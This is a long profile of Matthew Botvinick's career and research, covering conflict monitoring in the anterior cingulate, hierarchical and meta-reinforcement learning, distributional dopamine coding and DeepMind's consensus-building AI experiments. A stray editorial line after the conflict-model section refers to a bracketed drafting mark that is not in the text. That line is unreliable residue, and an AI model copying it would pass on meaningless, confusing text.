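# Matthew Botvinick: a career from psychiatry and neuroscience to DeepMind, Yale Law School and Anthropic

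## Medical training and the study of mental control, up to 2015

Matthew Botvinick is a cognitive neuroscientist and AI researcher who first trained as a psychiatrist. He leads work on AI and the rule of law, the principle that people in power are subject to the law and answerable under it, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 11 March 2026 that Anthropic had named him among the founding hires of the Anthropic Institute, its in-house body for studying how powerful AI affects society. *Matthew Botvinick*, a profile by the civic-education organisation iCivics, says he is also a fellow at Yale Law School and wrote *AI and Political Freedom*. He previously spent about twenty years in universities, then worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

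| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Bachelor's degree, Stanford University |
| 1994 | MD, Cornell University |
| 2001 | PhD, Carnegie Mellon University |
| To 2007 | Assistant Professor of psychiatry and psychology, University of Pennsylvania |
| 2007–2016 | Faculty member, Princeton University (full Professor from July 2013) |
| From 2016 | DeepMind: Director of Neuroscience Research, later Senior Director of Research |
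| By March 2026 | Fellow, Yale Law School |
| From March 2026 | Lead for AI and the rule of law, Anthropic |

The degree years come from the Simons Foundation's *Matthew Botvinick, M.D., Ph.D*. Sources disagree on the field of his doctorate and on his Princeton title. The Simons Foundation and Carnegie Mellon both describe the doctorate as one in psychology and cognitive neuroscience, while iCivics gives the field as "neural basis of cognition". That wording probably comes from the Center for the Neural Basis of Cognition in Pittsburgh, which Botvinick gave as an address in 2001. Anthropic calls him "Professor in Neural Computation" at Princeton, which looks more like a description of his field than a rank. Princeton University's *Board approves 15 faculty promotions* (2013) reports that the trustees promoted him to full professor, in psychology and the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, from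 1 July 2013, so he held that rank only for his last few years there.

### From psychiatry to neural networks

Botvinick wanted to study the mind before he wanted to be a doctor. According to Hartle's (2019) profile for Carnegie Mellon, *Thinking Outside the Brain*, he opened his first biology textbook as a teenager, turned to the section on the brain and found nothing about attention, memory or personality. He went into medicine instead. At Cornell, he mentioned this disappointment to the physician supervising his psychiatry rotation, who gave him the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators. He stayed up all night reading them.

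In Botvinick's view, Carnegie Mellon was then the only place where he could have done the graduate work he wanted. He earned his doctorate there while completing a residency in psychiatry, and later became board-certified in psychiatry. Neurotree, an online academic family tree, lists Jonathan Cohen and David Plaut as his doctoral advisers and gives his thesis title as *The Regulation of Control: Two Computational Studies*.

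The books that kept him up described how to model thought with neural networks, which are made of simple connected units whose connection strengths change with learning. Each unit has a number called its activation. An active unit raises the activation of units it connects to positively and lowers the activation of those it connects to negatively. The modeller feeds a pattern into some of the units, lets activation spread, and reads the result off others.

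A model of reading that McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1981 shows how competition between units can make a choice that seems to need a decision-maker. The model has one layer of units for line segments, one for letters and one for four-letter words. Given the letters F and I followed by two blanks, the units for FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE all start to become active, and each inhibits the others. Eventually one word wins, and its activation fills in the missing letters, without a separate unit to select the word. Botvinick's best-known theory starts from this kind of competition.

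His first widely known experiment was on the sense of owning one's body. For *Rubber Hands "Feel" Touch That Eyes See*, a one-page paper published in *Nature* in 1998, Botvinick and Cohen seated people with their left arm hidden behind a screen and a lifelike rubber left hand in view. The experimenters stroked the hidden hand and the rubber hand in time with two paintbrushes. Many participants came to feel the touch where they saw the brush, and felt that the rubber hand was their own. When they closed their eyes and pointed to their real left hand, they tended to miss in the direction of the rubber one, and by more the longer they said the illusion had lasted. The pointing test matters because people can tell an experimenter what they think he wants to hear, but an error in pointing is harder to fake. The result suggests that the sense of owning a body part depends on how the brain reconciles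 sight, touch and the felt position of the limbs, and that this sense can become mistaken within minutes.

At Pennsylvania he turned to everyday routines, such as making a cup of coffee. A research award from 2002 to 2006, described on Neurotree, funded work on these routines and on how stroke or head injury disrupts them. The older account held that the brain stores such routines as explicit plans containing sub-plans. Botvinick used recurrent networks, whose units feed back into themselves and so carry a trace of what has just happened, to ask whether a system with no stored plan could still get the steps in order. He moved to Princeton in 2007 and ran a laboratory there until 2015, when he went to DeepMind on sabbatical.

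### Conflict monitoring

Cognitive control is the ability to act on a goal when habit or distraction pulls towards another response. Psychologists often measure it with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. If the word RED appears in green ink, people answer more slowly, because reading is automatic and naming colours is not.

By the late 1990s, several theories explained what mental control does once it is active, but they explained much less about what activates it. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, objected that this left control as a homunculus, a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in. They proposed that part of the brain detects competition between responses and signals that more control is needed, a process they called conflict monitoring. The proposal has two parts, and the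 evidence for them is not equally good. The first is that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responds to conflict. The second is that this response causes control to increase.

The anterior cingulate was hard to explain because it was active in scans of people doing tasks with little in common: the Stroop task, thinking of a verb to go with a noun, moving a joystick in a direction they chose, or simply making a mistake. Its activity during mistakes had encouraged the view that it detects errors. In 1998 Carter, Braver and colleagues, including Botvinick, tested that view. Participants in a scanner watched a string of letters and pressed one key for an X that followed an A, and another key for everything else. Since 70% of the trials were A followed by X, people came to expect the pair, so a different letter after an A, or an X after a different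 letter, created a conflict even when they answered correctly. The anterior cingulate was active on errors, but the same spot was also more active on correct trials with conflict, when an error detector should not respond.

According to the rival "selection-for-action" theory, the anterior cingulate cortex exerts control itself by picking out the object a person should act on. Both this theory and the conflict-monitoring theory predict that the region will be active during difficult tasks, so comparing a hard task with an easy one cannot show which is right. In *Conflict monitoring versus selection-for-action in anterior cingulate cortex* (1999), Botvinick, Nystrom and three colleagues found a case where the two theories make opposite predictions.

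They used the flanker task, in which a person sees a row of five letters and reports the middle one, ignoring the rest. SSSSS is a compatible trial, and SSHSS an incompatible one. Earlier work had shown that the distracting letters interfere less just after an incompatible trial, as though the difficulty had made people concentrate. An incompatible trial that follows a compatible one should therefore involve weak selection and high conflict, because people are concentrating less and the flanking letters distract them more. The same trial following an incompatible one should involve strong selection and low conflict. The region should be more active in the first case if it registers conflict, and in the second if it does the selecting.

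It was more active in the first. (One sentence in the 2001 article reports the opposite, but this is evidently a slip, because it contradicts the article's own prediction and the abstract of the 1999 paper.) The comparison holds the stimulus fixed and varies only what came before it, which makes it a much better test than the usual contrast of hard trials with easy ones. A companion study with the Stroop task varied how often mismatched words appeared. Activity on mismatched trials was higher in blocks where they were rare and people were less prepared for them.

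### A number for conflict

In the 2001 article, Botvinick and his co-authors turned the idea into a model. They took three published networks, which simulated the Stroop task, word completion and the flanker task, and added to each a single unit that measures conflict among the competing units. They left the networks otherwise unchanged.

For the measure they borrowed a quantity that the physicist John Hopfield had defined for networks in 1982, called energy. With two responses that inhibit each other it comes down to a product:

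conflict = (activation of response 1) × (activation of response 2) × (strength of their mutual inhibition)

Suppose the strength is 1. If one response has an activation of 0.9 and the other 0.1, conflict is 0.09. If both have an activation of 0.5, conflict is 0.25, nearly three times as high. If one response is fully active and the other inactive, conflict is zero. Multiplying the activations distinguishes these cases, whereas adding them would give the same total each time.

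The added unit behaved as the scans suggested it should. Conflict was highest for mismatched Stroop words, and it was higher and lasted longer when the reading network had to complete FI than when it received FISH in full. In the flanker network, random noise sometimes caused errors by pushing the wrong response over its threshold before the network had finished processing the stimulus.

(The bracketed word just above is a stray drafting mark and should be deleted.)

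After a mistake, processing continues and the correct response becomes active, briefly overlapping with the incorrect one. Conflict between the two therefore peaks just after the mistake. This timing fits an electrical signal that researchers had already recorded from the scalp. The signal begins around the time of an error and peaks 100 to 150 milliseconds later. On this account, the brain does not need a separate mechanism to detect its errors.

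The second half of the article closes the loop from conflict back to control. After each trial the model updates the strength of control, C, from the conflict on that trial, E:

C(next) = λ × C(now) + (1 − λ) × (αE + β)

Here α and β set the scale, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly control changes. For the flanker task, the modellers used λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08. C was the attention paid to the middle letter, out of a total of 3. Suppose C starts at 1, so that attention is even across the row, and a trial produces a conflict of 0.2 (an invented figure). C then rises to about 1.48, and the attention paid to each side drops to 0.76. If the trial produced no conflict, C would rise only to 1.04.

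With this rule, the network showed less interference after incompatible trials, as people do. It also reproduced the weaker Stroop effect seen when mismatched words are common, and the tendency to become slower and more accurate after a mistake. The modellers tuned λ, α and β separately for each task, so the close numerical fits are weaker evidence than the fact that one mechanism produced all three effects in the right direction.

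### Objections and a broader theory

Botvinick and colleagues conceded that the evidence for the second half, that the cingulate changes control, was "more indirect". Critics soon doubted that any such adjustment occurred.

Mayr, Awh and Laurey argued that people might respond faster on the second of two incompatible trials because they remember the last stimulus, not because they are concentrating harder. The flanker task has only four stimuli, so when one incompatible trial follows another, half the time it shows exactly the same row of letters, and people respond faster to something they have just seen. An exact repeat is impossible when an incompatible trial follows a compatible one. In 2003 they reported that the effect vanished from their flanker data once they excluded exact repeats.

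*Anterior cingulate conflict monitoring and adjustments in control* (2004) answered with a Stroop experiment that controlled for repetition. Cingulate activity on conflict trials still predicted both greater activity in the prefrontal cortex, further forward in the brain, and an adjustment in behaviour afterwards. This is good evidence that the adjustment can be real, but weaker evidence about its cause, since a scan can show that activity in one region precedes a change without showing that the activity produces the change. Work on monkeys bears on the question of cause, and a 2009 review by Mansouri, Tanaka and Buckley gave the pivotal role in adjusting control to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes.

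Another objection concerns the first half of the theory, that the region detects conflict. Trials with conflict take longer, so a region that is simply active for as long as a person works on a problem would look like a conflict detector. Grinband and colleagues argued in 2011 that this is what the scans show. Botvinick and others replied in a paper that the online bibliography *Matt M. Botvinick* lists as *Errors of interpretation and modeling*. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because conflict slows responses in the model too.

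Botvinick later revised his own view. At Princeton he studied why thinking hard feels costly, and found that people tend to avoid the more demanding task when given a choice. A system that raised control whenever it met conflict would not account for that cost or for whether the task was worth doing. In 2013 Amitai Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed that the anterior cingulate estimates the "expected value of control", which is the expected payoff from applying a given amount of control minus the cost of applying it. Suppose concentrating harder raises the chance of winning a prize from 0.6 to 0.9, at a cost in effort worth 2 points. The effort is worthwhile for a prize of 10 points, where the expected gain is 3 points, but not for a prize of 5, where it is 1.5.

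Conflict remains in this theory as one of several signs that more control might be worthwhile. Using several signs lets the theory cover findings on reward and effort that the 2001 version left out. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost anything that matters to a decision can alter the value of control.

The original idea is still in use, but with caution about the anatomy. HED's *Inhibitory control and conflict monitoring*, part of a catalogue of laboratory tasks, cites the 2001 article as its fundamental reference for conflict monitoring but describes the process only as "proposed" to recruit the anterior cingulate. That wording seems right, because the region's response to conflict is well documented, but whether conflict is what it computes, and whether it then drives control, remain open questions.

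### Learning in nested subtasks

Botvinick's other main line of research at Princeton concerned reinforcement learning, or learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. Such learning happens by trial and error, without explicit instructions, according to NYU's profile of his Princeton colleague, *Yael Niv*.

The reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected, drives this kind of learning. Someone who expects a reward of 0.5 and gets 1 has an error of +0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation rises by a tenth of that error, to 0.55. When rewards match expectations, the error is zero and learning stops. An error can also arise before any reward comes, if new information makes the reward seem nearer or further away. The idea became central to neuroscience in the 1990s, when researchers found that certain dopamine cells in monkeys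 fire in this pattern.

Plain reinforcement learning works poorly on long tasks. If the only reward for making coffee is the finished cup, a learner has to work out which of dozens of small movements led to it. Computer scientists had addressed this by grouping actions into subtasks, each with its own subgoal, and treating the completion of a subgoal as a kind of internal reward. In 2009 Botvinick, Niv and the computer scientist Andrew Barto proposed that the brain does something similar. According to Princeton University's *People*, this work brought these methods to the study of the prefrontal cortex.

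Under the proposal, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, there should be prediction errors about subgoals even when the distance to the final reward has not changed. José Ribas-Fernandes, a graduate student in the laboratory, tested this with Botvinick and others in a study published in 2011. Participants played a video game in which they drove a truck to pick up a package and then delivered it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place. For example, it might move from a spot 4 steps from the truck and 6 from the house to one 6 steps from the truck and 4 from the house. The whole trip would still be 10 steps, so a learner who tracked only the delivery would have no reason to react, but one who treated the pickup as a subgoal should register a negative prediction error because the package was now further away.

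Recordings from the participants' scalps showed a response like the one that follows disappointing news about a reward, and brain scans showed activity in the anterior cingulate, the same region as in the conflict studies. When participants had to choose between two packages that required travelling the same total distance, they showed no consistent preference for the nearer one, which suggests that they didn't find picking up a package rewarding in itself.

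This supports the idea of errors at the level of subgoals, but it does not show where subgoals come from, because the game supplied them. Botvinick and Niv studied that question in a project from 2012 to 2015. They hypothesized that people divide a task at its bottlenecks, the points through which many routes pass, like a doorway between two rooms.

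## Neuroscience research at DeepMind

Botvinick began a sabbatical at DeepMind in 2015. He told Hartle that he went to see what the company was doing in machine learning, and "I never left". The Simons Foundation and iCivics give 2016 as the year he joined, probably because he came as a visitor and gave up his Princeton post for a permanent one at DeepMind the next year.

By October 2019 he was Director of Neuroscience Research, with a team of 50, and he still held that title in July 2020. Later biographies call him Senior Director of Research but don't say when he was promoted. He was also an honorary professor at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a centre at University College London for mathematical theories of the brain and learning. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, lists his Gatsby affiliation by November 2016. He still used it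 a year later for a talk listed on the University of Oxford's *Dr Matthew Botvinick* page.

### The exchange between neuroscience and AI

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2017 he, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Botvinick published an article in the journal *Neuron* on why an AI company should study the brain. They gave two reasons. First, engineers can get ideas for new methods from the brain. For example, DeepMind's Atari-playing system stored its past moves and trained on them again, much as the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, replays recent experience during rest. Second, if neuroscientists find that the brain uses something similar to an existing AI method, engineers have more reason to keep working on that method.

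The argument from validation has limits because brains, unlike computers, run on slow cells and very little energy. Finding a method in the brain shows that it can work as part of a general intelligence, but not that it is the best choice for a machine.

Botvinick talked about how AI benefits from neuroscience on *BI 021 Matt Botvinick* (2018), an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired. He also discussed giving machines a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know and want, so that machines could understand each other and people could understand the machines. His conference papers from that year include "Machine Theory of Mind", listed in ML Anthology's *Botvinick, Matthew*.

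He spoke at more length in July 2020, in *Matt Botvinick*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He thought neuroscientists understood a good deal about what the brain computes, though only coarsely, and that new instruments let them watch single neurons, and even the branches of a neuron, at work. But he saw a "yawning gap" between these two kinds of knowledge, because nobody could explain how the neurons carried out the computations.

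As a graduate student, Botvinick had worried that psychological terms such as "attention" were only metaphors, since no one could point to the mechanism. He found reassurance in the history of genetics. Biologists worked productively with the idea of a gene long before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and it helped them see what kind of mechanism to look for. He thought psychology could guide neuroscience in the same way, and that recording neurons without a behaviour to explain was "at best groping around at random".

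Artificial networks offered one way to bridge the gap. Researchers train a network on a task they have also given to a rat, monkey or person, then compare the network's units with the subject's neurons. Botvinick said the two had repeatedly looked "hauntingly similar" since the 1980s. In a 2020 World Wide lecture, *Deep reinforcement learning and its neuroscientific implications*, he pointed out that most such comparisons used networks trained on labelled examples, for instance to classify images. His own group's best-known results came from networks that learned from rewards.

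### Learning without changing the weights

By 2016, deep reinforcement learning, which trains many-layered neural networks using rewards, had produced systems that could beat people at Atari games and Go. But these systems needed enormous amounts of practice, and each usually mastered only one kind of task. People, by contrast, learn new tasks faster after experience with related ones. Botvinick gave the example of a third foreign language, which is easier to learn than the first because you already know what learning a language involves.

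Wang and colleagues, with Botvinick as the last of nine authors, tried to get this effect through meta-reinforcement learning, or training on many related tasks so that a system becomes able to learn new ones quickly. They used a recurrent network, the kind Botvinick had used to model everyday routines, and told it after every choice what it had done and what reward it had received. In outline:

activity now = f(activity before, last action, last reward; weights)

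During training, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights, or connection strengths, over thousands of tasks. The researchers then freeze the weights and present a new task. Only the network's activity can now change, so if the network still improves, the learning must be happening in that activity.

The simplest task was a choice between two slot machines. Each had its own chance of paying out, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the network had 100 plays to find the better one before facing a new pair. After training the network on 20,000 pairs, the team froze its weights and tested it on 300 more. It did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for this problem, but not as well as Gittins indices, which the team treated as the optimum. Without the reward input, it performed at chance. These results are averages for the best five of 100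 training configurations, so a typical run would have done worse.

The learned procedure also used whatever the tasks had in common. In one version, the two machines' chances of paying out always added up to 1, so when one failed to pay out, that was evidence that the other had a better chance. Networks trained on these linked pairs did better on them than networks trained on independent pairs, but worse on independent pairs.

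Another version had eleven machines and five plays per game. Nine machines paid 1 and one paid 5, and their positions changed from game to game. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount showed which machine paid 5. Playing the eleventh machine first earns 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for picking one of the other ten at random. But it guarantees a 5 on each of the remaining four plays, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the ten machines one by one until the 5 turns up earns 11 on average. The trained network played the eleventh machine first.

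In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow had seen a similar effect in monkeys. He repeatedly offered them two objects, one of which always hid food, and then replaced both with new ones. After enough practice, the monkeys needed only one try with a new pair to choose correctly from then on. Wang and colleagues built a version with photographs on a simulated screen. After training, with its weights frozen, the network also chose correctly from the second trial onwards when shown photographs it had never seen. However, even with the best design and settings, only 43% of training runs reached this level.

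Other researchers had the same idea at about the same time. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which applied the method to human choices, credits Duan and colleagues with a 2016 version called RL². If training succeeds completely, the network behaves like an ideal statistician who knows what range of tasks to expect.

### A model of the prefrontal cortex

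The network reminded several neuroscientists on the project of the prefrontal cortex, which also has many looping connections and holds information in its ongoing activity. In 2018 Wang, Botvinick and others proposed in *Nature Neuroscience* that the prefrontal cortex works as a meta-reinforcement learning system. On their account, dopamine slowly adjusts connections there over many experiences. The resulting activity is a second, faster learning procedure, which can follow rules quite different from those of the dopamine system.

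They tested this by giving simulated networks tasks from published experiments. People learn faster when the odds of reward keep changing, because old information goes out of date sooner, and one network also raised its effective learning rate in those conditions. Some of its units tracked recent choices, rewards and the value of each option, as prefrontal neurons in monkeys do.

The model also explained an odd finding about dopamine. Monkeys in one experiment had two targets, only one of which gave a reward at any time, and the rewarded target sometimes switched. Once a monkey had discovered the switch at one target, its dopamine cells responded differently to the other target too, before it had collected any reward there. A learner that only updates what it has directly experienced wouldn't show this effect, but the network did because it had learned during training that the two targets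 always switch together.

Another test was the "two-step task", which neuroscientists use to separate habit from planning. In the version Wang and colleagues had used in 2016, option A leads to room 1 three times in four and to room 2 otherwise, and option B does the reverse. One room usually gives a reward. Suppose you choose A, end up in room 2 by chance, and win. A habit-based learner repeats A because a reward followed it, while a planner switches to B, which is more likely to lead to room 2. The network behaved like the planner, although the algorithm that trained it does no planning. Wang and colleagues interpreted this result cautiously, because a learner can also produce this pattern without planning.

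Matching old experiments is fairly weak evidence for a theory of the brain. A network trained until it earns close to the maximum reward will resemble any animal that is good at the task, whatever mechanism the animal uses. The better test is whether slow and fast learning depend on different processes, as the theory requires. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), Hattori and colleagues found in 2023 that they do. In a task where the better option kept switching, improvement from one session to the next depended on changes in the connections of the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, while adjustment within a session depended on that region's ongoing activity.

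Hattori studied mice, and Botvinick doubted how far mice could stand in for people. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he often saw mice take a very long time on tasks a person would find trivial, and concluded that they lacked the flexibility he wanted to explain. Mouse researchers would answer that the tasks were unnatural for a mouse, and he considered the question open.

### Optimistic and pessimistic dopamine cells

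The other major result began with a question from Will Dabney, an AI researcher at DeepMind. On the standard account, dopamine cells signal the reward prediction error, and all measure it against the same expectation, the average reward. Dabney had helped develop distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the whole range of possible rewards. The method could at least double the performance of deep learning systems. He asked Zeb Kurth-Nelson, a neuroscientist in Botvinick's group, whether dopamine might work the same way, and the two brought Botvinick in.

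A guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 have the same average, but the difference matters for many decisions. A system that predicts only averages tends to represent the two situations alike, so it cannot tell them apart when a later task depends on the difference. Botvinick thought the method helped machines partly because it avoids this problem.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, described how a small change to the usual rule lets a group of units learn the whole range. Each unit i has its own prediction, V, and its own error, which for a single reward is δ = reward − V. It then updates the prediction with one of two learning rates:

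if δ is positive: V(next) = V + α⁺ × δ

if δ is zero or negative: V(next) = V + α⁻ × δ

The two rates are equal in the standard rule, but here they differ from unit to unit. Each unit settles where its upward and downward adjustments balance.

If rewards are 0 or 10 with equal chance, a unit that weights positive errors three times as much as negative ones settles at 7.5. A reward of 10 then gives an error of +2.5, which counts as 7.5 after the weighting, and a reward of 0 gives an error of −7.5, so the two cancel. A unit with the opposite weighting settles at 2.5, and a balanced unit at 5. If the reward is always 5, all three settle at 5. The spread between the units therefore carries information about risk that the average leaves out. An "optimistic" unit's prediction leans toward the better outcomes but stays within the range of possible rewards.

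If dopamine cells work like this, the same reward should make some fire more and others fire less. The team looked for this in recordings that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had already made in mice. In one experiment, six mice received drops of water in seven randomly chosen sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 dopamine cells, the team found the reversal point, the drop size at which its response changed from a dip in firing to a rise. Under the standard theory, all the cells should have the same reversal point, apart from noise.

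The cells didn't all respond the same way. When a mouse received 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 cells fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. The differences were consistent, since reversal points from half of the trials predicted those from the other half, with a correlation of 0.58. They also appeared within a single animal. In the mouse with the most recorded cells, 6 of 16 responded above the normal rate and 5 below.

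In a second experiment, five other mice smelled odors that indicated a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Some cells responded to the 50% odor almost as they did to the 90% one, and others almost as they did to the 10% one. Of 31 cells, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic, compared with about 3 in total expected by chance.

Variety alone could have many causes, so testing the learning rule was more informative. Cells that respond more strongly to positive errors than to negative ones should be the optimists, with higher reversal points. Dabney and colleagues found a strong relationship of this kind. They could also use the cells' responses to approximately reconstruct the distribution of rewards the mice had received, including several of its peaks. This didn't work with simulated cells that followed the standard theory.

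The evidence was limited to 11 mice, in experiments designed for other purposes. Most of the cells were recorded in different sessions, and an animal's general expectations might have differed from one session to the next. The team checked for this by comparing the cells' optimism with the mice's licking, a sign of how much water they expected, and found no link. The researchers did not alter any cell's activity to see whether learning changed. Botvinick said his next thought after publishing such a paper was "I hope that replicates".

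### Later tests and rival explanations

Much of the later evidence is favourable. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, published in 2024, found optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys, the region Botvinick had studied in his work on conflict. As in the mice, more optimistic cells responded more strongly to positive errors. The study also examined cells during learning and found that they differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises.

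In 2025 Adam Lowet and colleagues reported in *Nature* that neurons in the mouse striatum, a major target of dopamine cells, encode the variation in rewards as well as their average. They trained mice on smells that predicted rewards with different averages and different amounts of variation. Destroying the dopamine input disrupted the information about variation but not about the average. Neurons with D1 dopamine receptors mainly represented the better outcomes, and those with D2 receptors the worse ones.

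This supports the theory more strongly than the 2020 recordings did, because the experiment was designed to address the question and interfered with the dopamine system. It also changes the theory by giving an important role to two opposed types of cell that receive dopamine, a possibility Dabney and colleagues had mentioned in 2020. The evidence is less independent than it looks, though, because Uchida co-wrote both *Nature* papers and Kurth-Nelson worked on the monkey study.

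Lee and colleagues offered another explanation for the differences between dopamine cells in 2024, arguing that each cell may receive information about different features of a situation and so calculate a different error. The monkey study counts against this as a full explanation, at least in the cortex, because a neuron's optimism stayed the same when the features of the stimuli changed. Jeong and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2022. They argued that dopamine does not signal reward prediction errors at all, but helps animals work backwards from a reward to its cause. If they are right, the distributional theory would need a different basis. Most researchers still accept some version of the prediction-error account.

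### Neuroscience and today's AI

Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) wrote in a DeepMind post, *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, that the dopamine result increased their confidence that AI research was on the right track. But distributional learning had already worked well on Atari games, and the discovery in mice did not improve its performance. In both of its best-known projects, the group used an idea from AI to explain something about the brain.

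Botvinick described the relationship between neuroscience and AI as a "virtuous circle" in which each field had sometimes led. In 2020 he said that AI was "kind of ahead", but he expected neuroscience to be "pelting AI researchers with insights" before long.

Neuroscience has not driven the main advances in AI so far. The leading language models are based on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation, and on huge increases in text and computing power. In *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Middlebrooks (2024) interviewed Stachenfeld, a DeepMind researcher who had written a paper with Botvinick in his Princeton years. She said that neuroscience-inspired AI was not really what was going on. The ideas that today's systems take from the study of minds and brains are mostly old ones, such as neural networks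 and reinforcement learning. Companies now use reinforcement learning, which grew partly out of research on animals, to train language models.

Meta-learning is a partial exception, though DeepMind's research on it resembles later work on language models more than it influenced that work. A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions while its weights stay fixed, and OpenAI's researchers described this as a form of meta-learning when they introduced GPT-3 in 2020. Botvinick told Fridman that this kind of learning was bound to appear in any system that had a memory and was trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. GPT-3 developed it by learning to predict text, without reinforcement learning, so the effect seems to be more general than he suggested.

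Botvinick himself still emphasized what AI could do for the study of the mind. In the summary of a later Simons Foundation lecture, *AI as a Window on Human Intelligence*, he treats AI's importance as a technology as obvious and focuses on the less obvious opportunity it offers to understand human intelligence.

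## AI that helps groups reach agreement

While Botvinick's group was finishing its work on dopamine, some members were already moving to a different subject. In October 2019 he told Hartle that he was exploring how AI could help people cooperate and make decisions in their own interests, while avoiding "anything coercive or deceptive". In July 2020 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people in his group had "pivoted pretty hard" from cognitive psychology and neuroscience to experiments on how people interact with AI.

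The change came from asking what AI research was for. He thought it should make human life better, and that this was much harder than it sounded, especially with systems that keep learning. He called the problem of keeping such systems from harming people "hugely important", but he also wanted researchers to work out what success would look like. For AI that could do whatever it wanted, he asked "what do we want them to want". He didn't think engineers should answer that alone, because everyone has to live with systems that only a few people can build.

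People want different things, so an AI serving several people has to weigh their preferences against each other. This is the subject of social choice theory, a branch of economics. Botvinick's team had started reading it, along with some political theory, but was trying to run experiments rather than write philosophy papers.

Botvinick also thought AI researchers paid too much attention to ability. He cited the Princeton psychologist Susan Fiske, who found that people judge each other on warmth as well as competence. For him, the ultimate Turing test was whether people would be comfortable calling an AI "a good guy" without feeling duped. He doubted that anyone could design warm behaviour by hand, but thought a system might learn it from people. The experiments he later co-authored dealt with conflicting preferences, not warmth.

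### An AI that competes for votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues asked whether an AI could design a way of sharing money that people would vote for. Botvinick was the tenth of eleven authors.

Four people played an online investment game for ten rounds at a time. In each round one player received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same smaller number, or 10 as well in some groups. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three standard rules divide it like this:

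| Rule | Basis for sharing | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, so they earn more by contributing nothing and still taking a share of what the others put in. The libertarian rule removes that temptation but preserves the starting inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule helps the poorer players but gives the richest little reason to contribute.

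The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how earlier participants had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. Finally, 2,508 new participants played under the AI's rule and under one of the standard rules, and voted on which to use in a bonus game for more money.

The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against strict egalitarian sharing, 60.8% against libertarian sharing and 54.5% against liberal egalitarian sharing. In the most unequal groups, it won 47.4% against liberal egalitarian sharing, which is not reliably different from a tie. The AI's rule was close to liberal egalitarian sharing, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. People apparently liked a rule that compensated players who started with less and punished free riders.

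The team also trained a version on simulated players who maximized their own earnings. This version favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the richest stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the version trained on imitations of real people. In another test, 61 former players trained for about an hour to share out the fund, and earned £2 for every vote they won. The AI's rule won 63.3% of the votes against them from 244 new players.

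A rule chosen by majority vote can mistreat a minority. In this game the poor always outnumber the rich, so what benefits the majority usually helps the disadvantaged too, but this may not be true on other questions. Koster and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested building protection for minorities into the AI's objective. They also denied supporting "AI government" and described the method as a way to develop proposals that elected people would still decide on.

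### Statements written for a group

Outcomes in the investment game are numbers of coins, but political disagreements are mostly about reasons and wording. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) turned to disagreements expressed in words in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Botvinick was again tenth of eleven authors and, according to the paper, helped conceive the project.

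In the study, 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups, wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to renationalize the railways. The team fine-tuned (further trained) Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, for this task. The model read a group's opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements. A second model, the reward model, predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft, and a formula combined the predictions into a score for the group.

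The choice of formula is a moral one. Suppose the predicted agreement of four people is 6, 6, 6 and 2 for one draft, and 5, 5, 5 and 4 for another. The first draft has the higher average, 5 to 4.75. The second wins, 4 to 2, under a rule based only on the least satisfied person, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls. The team trained the system to handle a range of formulas between these two. In practice, the choice did not reliably change how people rated the statements, perhaps because the drafts that did best on average already accommodated dissenters.

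More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those of the same model without fine-tuning. They also preferred their favourite statement from the system to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time, though group members had not written their opinions to win agreement. On questions that divided a group, one of the system's statements won at least mild agreement from every member 40.8% of the time.

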